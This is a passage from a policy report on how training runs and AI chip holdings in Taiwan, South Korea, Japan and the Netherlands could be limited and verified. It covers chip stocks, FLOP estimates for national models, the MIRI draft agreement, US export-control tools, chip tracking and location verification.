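The best-known Dutch AI chip designer is Axelera AI in Eindhoven. Its first chip, Metis, has a TPP of about 1,700 and runs trained models in devices such as cameras and industrial machines. The company rates its next chip, Europa, at 629 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,000. That is just above the US threshold, although Europa was not designed for training large models.

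### Totals by stock

The table combines the firmest figures for each country. Planned and delivered chips appear separately where possible.

| Country | US-designed AI chips | Local designs made with US machines or software | Free of controlled US technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1,760 in Nano 4, 512 in Taipei-1 and 10,000 planned with Foxconn; no national count | Few data center chips under local brands | No known AI chips |
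| South Korea | 260,000 planned; 10,000 confirmed in use by the government, which has "secured" the equivalent of 21,000 B200s | Most of the world's high-bandwidth memory; 4,000 FuriosaAI cards by January 2026; no count for Rebellions | No known AI chips |
| Japan | More than 10,000 at SoftBank and 6,128 in ABCI 3.0; no national count | MN-Core chips; number unpublished | No known AI chips |
| Netherlands | 352 H100s in Snellius; no national count | Axelera's chips, mostly for use outside data centers; number unpublished | No known AI chips |

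### Who trains large models

South Korea is the most active of the four countries. It produced nine notable language models in 2025, compared with 104 from the United States, 62 from China and six from Europe, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data.

Few developers publish the FLOP they used, but many publish enough to estimate it. A common approximation is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

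Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only those count. The parameter and token figures below come from the developers' own reports, published between 2024 and January 2026:

| Developer | Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
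|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research, South Korea | EXAONE 4.0 | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| National Institute of Informatics, Japan | LLM-jp-3 172B | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| SK Telecom, South Korea | A.X K1 | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| LG AI Research, South Korea | K-EXAONE | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Upstage, South Korea | Solar Open 100B | 12 billion | 19.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
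| Preferred Networks, Japan | PLaMo-100B | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

All six training runs would have exceeded the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A public research institute did one of them, so the limit would affect others besides a few large companies. The newest runs are probably bigger, given how much computing power Korea has bought since.

These models still used far less computing power than the largest ones. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025, nearly 200 times as much as LG used for EXAONE 4.0. A limit set at 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered any model in the table. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training computation in Epoch's database of notable models, according to an August 2026 chart by Poleg.

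Known projects in Taiwan and the Netherlands are smaller. Foxconn trained its FoxBrain model in about four weeks on 120 H100s, too few to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. FoxBrain was built on Llama 3.1, which Meta had already trained in the United States with several times 10²⁴ FLOP. In the Netherlands, the public GPT-NL project has used the Snellius computer to train a Dutch language model from scratch. All 352 Snellius H100s would need about a month at half their top speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

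Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and assigns each to the country where its main developer is based, which may not be where it was trained. Preferred Networks, for example, trained PLaMo-100B on computers rented from Google. The National Institute of Informatics also started its training run on Google's computers, then moved to those of a Japanese company, Sakura Internet. To know what ran on its territory, a government would need records from data centers as well as a list of its developers.

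### Chips made without American technology

The third stock is probably close to zero for AI chips in all four countries. One essential American machine is enough for a whole production line to meet the US production test, so the test can cover a larger share of chips than the US share of the chipmaking equipment market. That market share is about 45 percent, according to an undated supply-chain guide from the research group MacroPolo. The same guide puts the US share of the market for chip designs and design software at 85 percent.

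Chinese chips do not change this estimate yet. Huawei said in late 2025 that it planned to sell its Ascend AI chips in South Korea, but SMIC, which makes their processors, relies on American machines it bought in earlier years. Huawei will also produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

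The stock could grow in two ways. Chinese companies could replace the American machines in their own fabs and export the chips, which might happen first with weaker chips made on older processes. Or an allied chipmaker could build a production line without American equipment. Tokyo Electron, Screen and ASM International already sell alternatives for many steps. Inspection machines would be harder to replace, because KLA dominates several kinds. ASML now gets the light source for its most advanced machines from San Diego and would have to get it from somewhere else. The chip designers would also have to give up American software.

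The MATCH Act could give allied companies a reason to start, but to escape its fallback controls they would also have to avoid control chips made in fabs that use American tools.

Even with strong motives, the change would be slow. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that new chipmaking capacity takes years to build under normal conditions. Rapidus had $15 billion in public support, 2-nanometer technology from IBM and access to the best American machines, but four years after its founding it had not sold a chip. A company that gave up American technology would probably need longer, so a large third stock in any of the four countries is unlikely before the 2030s.

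## Limits on computing power and training runs

Nearly every AI chip in the four host states is subject to the EAR, which gives the US government a legal starting point for limiting how much computing power the chips' owners hold and what they train. How far it could go depends on the limit. The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025.

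### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft sets three thresholds for training runs:

| Training run | Threshold in FLOP | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 10²² | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ | Ban |
| Any | 10²⁴ | Ban |

The middle threshold deals with existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many developers have published their models for anyone to download, so governments could not stop people from running them, but they could still try to stop anyone from improving them with a lot of extra training.

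The draft counts the operations a training run performs or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower the count by using numbers of a different precision.

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends a cautious choice because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to make a dangerous model. Better training methods have historically cut the FLOP needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. The draft agreement therefore allows the thresholds to change and restricts research into more efficient training.

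The hardware limit applies to what the draft calls a covered chip cluster, a group of AI chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. So would a single eight-chip B200 server, because a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100. Ten H200s would qualify on memory alone, although they are no faster than ten H100s. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so few households would come near the limit.

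The cap applies to unmonitored computing power, so a country could hold a million H100s if all of them were in declared facilities. However, the coalition running the agreement could limit how many chips the world's factories make each year.

A state that joined would have to:

- ban training runs above the limits, and refrain from them itself
- report every run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, with all the training code and data, and wait for US and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve it in writing
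- find every covered cluster within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and bring it into a declared facility
- give 14 days' notice before AI chips move or change hands, and wait for approval
- switch off chips if the coalition's technical body cannot verify how their owners are using them

Private owners could keep their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Large data centers would stay where they are. The draft adds registers, factory monitoring and inspections to check that states comply.

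This would be a severe change for South Korea. LG's EXAONE 4.0 used about 2.7 times the computing power at which training runs would be banned. Even a run a tenth of that size would have needed a Chinese inspector's approval. The limits could also tighten after Korea joined. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. The Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China as members, could then keep the lower threshold in place.

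### A milder proposal

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national laws. Companies would notify their own government before a training run of about 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, much as the builder of a nuclear plant must argue that the plant will be safe. Regulators might eventually have to approve each run in advance. Auditors would receive anonymized reports on how the largest data centers use their chips. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few companies, whereas the MIRI thresholds would probably have to fall.

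An international AI agency would align the national rules and check that states enforce them. Countries without approved rules could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield says the plan needs the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to take part, because they control the supply. The threat of losing chips might persuade an importer such as Saudi Arabia, but it is less persuasive in Taiwan, where TSMC makes them.

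Other proposals set widely varying limits. Some would let only a single international laboratory train above 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in four, including the MIRI draft. Of the other three, one bans runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The remaining two, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, require a license from 10²⁵ FLOP and ban runs from 10²⁷.

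Under all of these plans except the single laboratory, a Korean firm could do some large training runs with permission. The permission or the ban would still have to come from a law that applies in Korea.

### Ten thousand chips for 90 days

Suppose a company in an allied country runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days to train one model. Each chip can perform about 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 50 percent of this speed, a rate that Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, which gives:

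10,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The training run is 77 times the size at which the MIRI draft bans training and 7,700 times the size at which it requires approval. It is still below 10²⁶, so the company would not have to report it under Belfield's plan.

The total depends on the assumptions, but it would exceed the MIRI limits even if the company used 16-bit numbers and achieved only 40 percent of the chips' top speed. In that case, it would be about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 31 times the threshold for the ban.

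The table uses the original assumptions.

| Threshold in FLOP | What happens there | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft requires approval | 17 minutes | 2 |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft bans further training of existing models | 2.8 hours | 13 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft bans all training | 28 hours | 130 |
| 10²⁵ | Miotti and Aguirre require a license | 12 days | 1,300 |
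| 10²⁶ | Belfield requires notification | 117 days | 13,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and Aguirre ban training | 3.2 years | 130,000 |

The number of chips in the last column largely determines how hard a limit is to enforce. Few companies in the host states have 13,000 H100s in one place, and a government could probably list those companies from public sources. A university or a medium-sized company can own 130, and Snellius, the Dutch research computer, has 352.

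The draft's hardware limit does not exactly match its training limits. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that could stay outside monitored facilities, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would discourage most people. But the same chips could pass 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²³ in 73 days. An owner could therefore break the ban on further training of existing models with a cluster that nobody had to declare.

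### Capping computing power from Washington

BIS could slow the growth of an ally's computing power without that ally's consent. The simplest way would be to add South Korea to the list of countries where AI chips need a license, as it has done with Malaysia, and refuse applications above a yearly quota. The AI Diffusion Rule planned quotas of this kind for most second-tier countries. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that the rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and that companies had until May 15 to comment on it, so BIS can evidently impose a worldwide license requirement before hearing from anyone it affects.

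An agreement would limit how many chips a country or company has, whereas a quota limits only new deliveries. If a cap allowed a Korean company 20,000 H100s and it already had 30,000, refusing it new chips would still leave it 10,000 over the cap. The company would come under growing commercial pressure as competitors bought faster chips, but the age of its chips would make little difference to a limit measured in FLOP. Ten thousand working H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours of training whether they were new or six years old.

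License conditions could do more, because BIS can ask for commitments about chips that a company already owns. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) offers a partial model. It lets approved data centers in certain countries receive chips without a separate license for each shipment if they meet extra requirements. BIS could approve only operators that agreed to keep their total chip holdings below a cap. A company that wanted Nvidia's next generation of chips might well accept, but one satisfied with its existing chips could decline and keep them all.

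The 2024 program also required the government of the country hosting the data center to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

Withholding servicing is a weaker tool. BIS could require licenses for spare parts, software updates and repairs, and then deny the applications. Large clusters lose chips to faults all the time, so the owner would have to take parts from some machines to keep others running. But an H100 keeps working after Nvidia stops supporting it, unless it depends on a software key that has to be renewed.

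BIS has more power over illegally supplied chips. Its May 2026 guidance let genuine data center operators keep using their chips only "until further notice", according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). That wording suggests BIS believes it could order some of them to stop. Its best legal basis would be the existing prohibition on using goods supplied in violation of the EAR, which does not apply to a Korean company that bought its chips lawfully.

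If the Korean chip designer Rebellions sells a Samsung-made processor to a Korean cloud company, the sale is an in-country transfer, and BIS could require a license for it. If Samsung instead designed an AI chip, made it in its own fab and installed it in its own data center, the chip would still be subject to the EAR, but there would be no transfer to another end user for BIS to license. BIS could pressure Samsung by restricting the American equipment in the fab, but that could disrupt the world's supply of memory chips.

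Most chip resales between Korean companies also need no US license. If one company sold 5,000 H100s to another, the national total would stay the same, but the buyer might exceed a company cap. BIS could close this gap by restricting particular buyers, though it would still have to identify them.

The MIRI draft's cluster limit would be the hardest to copy in US law. An owner with ten H100s in each of two distant offices has no covered cluster, but connecting the 20 chips with a fast enough cable creates one. The draft would then require a declaration. Nothing has crossed a border or changed hands, and the chips may be doing the same work as before, so BIS has no transfer under the EAR to which it could attach that requirement.

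### An American rule against large training runs

The United States has a better legal argument for limiting training runs. Under the EAR, a change of end use within one country is a transfer, and BIS decides which end uses need a license. BIS could, without a treaty, require a license to export, reexport or transfer an AI chip for use in a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A Korean company that switched its chips from answering customers' questions to such a run would then need a license, which BIS could refuse.

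BIS already has most of the provisions such a rule would need. Its *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a license when a supplier knows an item is going to a restricted use, such as in certain supercomputers. Section 744.24 goes further by measuring computing power and distinguishing recommender systems from other AI work.

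There is a precedent for controls on training. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that access to AI chips for training models could help China and other arms-embargoed countries with military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. The statement covers chips sold to a foreign cloud provider that will train models for Chinese companies, and some in-country transfers, according to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded*. But the license requirement depends on knowing that the model will serve a military-intelligence or weapons purpose, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). A company training an ordinary chatbot would not need a license under that statement, however large the run.

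#### What the rule would cover

New sales would be easy to cover, because a dealer who knew that a customer planned a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need a license to deliver the chips. A company that moved existing chips from inference to a large training run would probably need a license too, if BIS defined training above the threshold as a separate end use.

The argument weakens when a company has already trained above the threshold. LG trained EXAONE 4.0 before any such rule existed. If LG used the same chips for another run of the same size, it could reasonably say that the chips' end use had not changed. BIS might answer that every run is a separate use, but then almost any new task on a computer would be a transfer, which the drafters of a one-sentence definition are unlikely to have intended. The same weakness affects BIS's claim over data centers that served Chinese customers before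 November 2026.

Timing is also a problem because BIS's end-use rules generally depend on what someone knows at the time of the export or transfer. A developer might plan a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, see the model still improving and continue past the limit of 10²⁴ without changing how it uses the chips. BIS could require a license for any run that might exceed the limit, but it would also need to decide whether several shorter runs on the same model count as one. The MIRI draft defines training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best settings. A US rule would need similar definitions, or companies would rename part of their training to stay under the limit.

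BIS might try to avoid the question by controlling what the company receives next. Each additional chip, spare part or piece of restricted software is a new export, which BIS could refuse to anyone who had done an unlicensed run. That would be a strong threat against a company such as Naver, which is waiting for 60,000 Nvidia chips, but would matter much less to a laboratory with 130 H100s and no plans to buy more. The laboratory would still have training tools if BIS cut off controlled software, because freely downloadable software is generally outside the EAR.

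The US could also try to limit foreign training runs by restricting the Americans who work for foreign developers. The existing rules on "support" by U.S. persons can cover contracts, services and employment, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. However, Congress authorized those controls for specific subjects, including weapons of mass destruction and foreign military or intelligence services. BIS probably could not extend them to ordinary commercial training runs without a new law, and even then a Korean company could give the work to its Korean staff.

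#### How BIS could learn of a breach

BIS could now estimate the size of many Korean and Japanese training runs from figures that the developers publish. If it began punishing large runs, those developers would have a good reason to stop publishing those figures.

Sales records would help identify who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Finding the chips is harder. Epoch's search for large data centers located only about 15 percent of the chips, though an intelligence agency could presumably find more.

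BIS has also asked exporters to look more closely at data centers that can supply more than 10 megawatts to servers with advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. About 10,000 H100s use that much power. A site of this size usually has large cooling equipment visible from above. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a computer program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but the test included only four smaller sites.

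A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container cooled by the kind of air conditioner many shops and offices use. They draw about 100 kilowatts, similar to what millions of ordinary commercial customers each draw. Electricity records might still reveal them, because a computing cluster tends to draw the same power day and night. But the local utility holds those records, and US law does not entitle BIS to see them.

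Even if BIS found the data center, a satellite image could not show whether the chips inside were training a model or running a finished one, or how many FLOP a training run had used. To learn this, BIS would need the operator's logs, a witness or a visit. It could require logs as a condition of a license, but a company breaking the rule would not have applied for one. US officials do visit foreign companies to check how they use American goods, with the host government's cooperation.

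A US limit on training runs would work much better at 10²⁶ FLOP than at 10²⁴. The few allied companies that could reach the higher limit within 90 days have data centers that are easy to spot, and they regularly need new chips. At the lower limit, BIS would have to find clusters a hundredth of that size, whose owners may not need anything more from the United States.

#### A rule that Washington can withdraw

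Speed is the best argument for using US law. BIS could put a training rule into effect while diplomats were still negotiating a treaty's definitions, and many large companies would obey it. But BIS can drop a rule just as quickly. To suspend the AI Diffusion Rule, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler only had to instruct BIS not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*.

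BIS can also keep a rule but change how it reviews license applications. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain AI chips to China. BIS could likewise keep a license requirement for large training runs but approve every application from a Korean or Japanese company.

China would have reasons to worry about relying on a US end-use rule to limit training runs in allied countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would decide whether to allow a run, and the US government might prefer its allies to have strong AI. Beijing could not prevent BIS from issuing a license, and BIS would not normally publish it. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, Chinese inspectors could block a run in Korea, and the Korean government would have to stop any run that lacked approval.

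The Korean government would have made no international commitment, so it could criticize the US rule or train a large model in its own national computing center without breaking one. Washington might still retaliate by withholding chips. If BIS repealed the rule, a Korean company could start a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP the same day, because no Korean law would prohibit it.

A state can also leave a treaty, but it usually has to give notice first, which gives the other parties some time to respond. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. Until a Korean withdrawal took effect, Korea would still have to prevent the training run, even if the US government no longer cared.

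## Declarations, production counts and inspections

A government can enforce a limit on chips or training only if it knows how many AI chips exist and where they are. Some limits also require it to know what the chips are doing. Most of this information is already in company records, but the companies are in several countries and no single company tracks a chip from manufacture to disposal.

### From the wafer to the scrapyard

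A fab makes chips on round silicon wafers 300 millimeters wide. The H100's processor covers about 814 square millimeters, so about 63 fit on a wafer. Some turn out faulty, and the share that works, called the yield, is one of a foundry's most closely guarded figures. TSMC publishes how many wafers it ships, about 4 million in the third quarter of 2025, but that total combines AI processors with chips for phones, cars and other products.

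An inspector who only counted wafers could miss many chips. If a fab finished 10,000 wafers of H100 processors with a yield of 70 percent but reported 65 percent, it would leave about three working processors per wafer undeclared, or more than 31,000 in total. 130 H100s are enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count the working processors themselves and watch the fab destroy the faulty ones.

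Packaging allows a second count, because a packaging plant joins each H100 processor to five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers delivered 500,000 stacks for H100s and the packagers reported 90,000 finished chips, 50,000 stacks would be unaccounted for, enough for another 10,000 chips. This check requires Korean records as well as Taiwanese ones. It also fails for a few designs that use no high-bandwidth memory, such as the wafer-sized processors that TSMC makes for the American firm Cerebras.

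A finished Nvidia chip has an identifying number that software can read. Nvidia knows which server maker or distributor bought the chip, the server maker knows who ordered the server, and the data center's operator knows which rack it is in. The records often stop there. A Korean company that sells used H100s to another Korean company generally has no duty to tell Nvidia or the US or Korean government. A recycler may receive a pallet of scrapped chips that is labeled as broken but includes some that work.

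### What the proposals would require

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. The most common measures are on-site inspectors and a register of chip locations, each included in seven. Six proposals would track chip production, and six would allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places where someone suspects a violation. Only three include inspections of fabs.

The MIRI draft gives the most detail:

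- Production. The coalition's technical body would monitor the plants that make AI processors and high-bandwidth memory, and then the testing, packaging and server assembly, until each chip reached a declared data center. A plant that it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
- Register. Each country would list the type, number and location of the chips in its covered clusters, with serial numbers where available and a description of how the chips are connected. It would update the list at least every 90 days.
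- Disposal. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage its parts without permission.
- Routine monitoring. Declared data centers would be under continuous watch, by means such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic.
- Challenge inspections. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. While they waited, officials could search vehicles leaving the site.

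The register would leave out groups of chips no larger than 16 H100s. Governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone was buying up small lots and combining them.

### What the verification studies found

Production tracking looks the most practical of these measures. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it technically sufficient today, because so few companies make the essential parts. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. With every new chip going straight into a monitored data center, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search is the weak point, since by Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate, on the order of a million advanced AI chips would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough effort to trace their owners.

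Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They expressly leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles but accept that these may stop a plan before the technical limits do, which is quite likely in the host states. Halting production is simple in that there are few plants to close, but only Taiwan's government could order TSMC to close one in Taiwan.

In an earlier study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could start immediately with simple methods. They would visit a data center, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none left. These methods require physical access to the building.

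It is much harder to establish what the chips have been doing. One method that Scher and Thiergart describe, compute accounting, works like an audit:

1. The operator keeps a record of every job its chips run.
2. Inspectors check the record, for example by rerunning parts of some jobs to see whether they get the same results.
3. They work out how much chip time remains unexplained and whether it would be enough for a banned training run.

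A data center with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors can verify 90 percent of them, 72,000 remain unverified. At half the chips' top 8-bit speed, those hours could supply about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's ban on new models but above its limit for further training of existing ones. If the same gap appeared every month, the unverified hours would be enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after four months. Inspectors would therefore have to verify nearly all chip-hours or keep a running total of the unverified ones.

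A third study, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would require special verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center, trusted by both sides, where records could be checked without exposing military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues see limited use for satellite images and other methods that need no cooperation from the country being checked.

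The studies reach different conclusions, but they agree that inspectors could count chips now if they were given access. They also agree that proving what the chips computed would take years of technical work, unless the operator accepted very intrusive monitoring or switched the chips off. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would need access to small Korean and Japanese data centers as well as a few giant ones.

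### What Washington can learn by itself

The best American source is the sales records of US chip designers. Exporters must keep records of controlled transactions for five years, and BIS can demand to see them. Nvidia's records would show most large purchases in the host states, at least as far as the first buyer. They would be much less useful for tracing used servers that a cloud company bought from a local dealer.

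License reports help less because most AI chip sales in the host states need no license. Foundries must also send BIS regular reports on some of the chips they make for "authorized" designers, including information about those designers. These reports can expose a front company, but they do not cover every wafer. Visits by US officials to foreign buyers are a weaker tool because they depend on the host government's cooperation.

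A 2021 Commerce Department request shows how much companies will volunteer. During a global chip shortage, the department asked chipmakers and their customers around the world for details of their stocks, orders and sales. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she had other ways to get the data. More than 150 companies and other organizations responded, including nearly every major chipmaker. TSMC said its answer contained no data on specific customers, and Samsung and SK Hynix also withheld customer details. Washington learned a good deal about the market as a whole, but a chip register would need the customer details that these three companies withheld.

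BIS can go further by issuing a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. American courts can require a foreign company under their jurisdiction to produce documents that it keeps abroad. In a 1987 case involving the French company Aérospatiale, the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not automatically block such an order, although judges should take the foreign country's interests into account. TSMC and Samsung are exposed to these orders because they have American fabs, while a small Korean cloud company with no business in the United States is not. Subpoenas also mainly obtain existing records for a particular investigation, so they are poorly suited to maintaining a register that needs an update every 90 days.

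Nvidia is beginning to collect some of this information itself. On November 30, 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia can impose this requirement by contract, without a new law in Korea or Japan. But the requirement lasts only as long as Nvidia wants it, and customers that already have enough older chips can stop buying from Nvidia.

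### Location reports from the chips

Congress may require something similar. In May 2025 eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. It would make companies such as Nvidia include location-verification technology in chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Like the MATCH Act, it was part of the pending defense bill in early December 2026, so chip owners in the host states did not yet have to comply with it.

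The bill would cover some chips that never cross a border. A text the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published that August requires location verification before a chip is exported, reexported or "in-country transferred in a foreign country". A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and delivers to a Taiwanese buyer could therefore need verification.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is more flexible. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" of its choice, which could be a feature of the chip or its software, or a program of "periodic on-site audits or inventories". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this wording and points out that an owner who can predict an audit can move incriminating chips beforehand. If Commerce chose audits, the auditors would still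 need permission to enter a Korean data center.

#### How a chip can prove where it is

The strictest option is to time a signal's round trip between a server and the chip. The server sends a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret digital key. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Seoul receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. It cannot be in Beijing, which is about 950 kilometers from Seoul. The chip's owner cannot make the signal travel faster, and delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away.

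This works only while the key stays secret. If someone copied it, an ordinary computer in Seoul could answer on behalf of a chip in Beijing. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem and think chips probably need better protection against tampering.

Taiwan is a harder case because it is so close to China. Fuzhou, China, is about 250 kilometers from Taipei, so a server in Taipei would need a reply within 2.5 milliseconds to rule out that a chip is in Fuzhou. Ordinary network delays can be longer than that. Several servers around the island would help, but they would have to be close to the chips.

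The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could meet them. This is Foster's account, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* gives the claim some support, reporting that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already uses something similar to track its own AI chips.

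#### What the reports would leave out

The bill is meant to catch chips diverted to China or another restricted destination. A report showing only that a chip is somewhere in South Korea would be enough for that, but Washington would not learn from it who owns the chip, which building it is in or whether it is training a model. Chips already installed when the rule took effect would probably be exempt until they changed hands or purpose, and few of them have the necessary features.

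Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced AI processor. Newsroom America reports that the chip could not connect until the license had been checked. If the United States could refuse or cancel that license, it could stop a Korean owner from running a chip that never left Korea. The bill would come closer than any other US measure to controlling what happens inside an allied data center. Nvidia would still have to build the check into new chips, and chips already in Korea would keep working without it.

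### Chips that Washington would miss

Some chips would escape most of these methods. When Samsung makes a processor for the Korean designer Rebellions and a Korean cloud company buys it, no American designer has a record of the sale. The sale needs no US license, so there is no license report. BIS might know that Rebellions is a Samsung customer but not how many chips it ordered or who has them now.

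If a company makes or orders chips for its own use, there may be no sale. Preferred Networks, for example, keeps its MN-Core processors for its own computers. An American location rule might apply when the foundry delivers them, but the company would have to build the location feature into a Japanese design.

These stocks are small today. FuriosaAI's first 4,000 cards, equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, would hardly matter under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. They might matter under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP if they could train models efficiently, because they have more than seven times the computing power needed to reach that limit in 90 days.

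### Entry and disclosure under host-state law

International law does not allow a state to exercise its powers on another state's territory without permission, a rule that the Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case in 1927. A US inspector therefore has no more right to enter a Korean data center than any other visitor. An invitation from the Korean government would satisfy international law, but the owner could still refuse entry unless a Korean law authorized someone to enter.

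Under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, for example, an official supervisor may enter any place, but needs the occupant's consent to enter a home. The supervisor must be appointed under Dutch law to check compliance with a particular set of rules. To have inspectors check a chip register, the Netherlands would first need a rule creating the register, and then an official, Dutch or foreign, with legal authority to supervise it.

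Compulsory declarations need a legal basis. A ministry can ask a company how many chips it has, but it cannot fine the company for not answering unless the law requires an answer.

#### South Korea's protected technologies

Disclosure may also be illegal, even for a company that wants to cooperate. South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology covers a list of "national core technologies", which includes methods for designing and making advanced memory and foundry chips. A company needs the government's approval to transfer such a technology abroad if public money helped develop it. Otherwise it must notify the government in advance, and the government can block the transfer. Since July 2025, people who illegally send a core technology abroad have faced at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won, more than $4 million.

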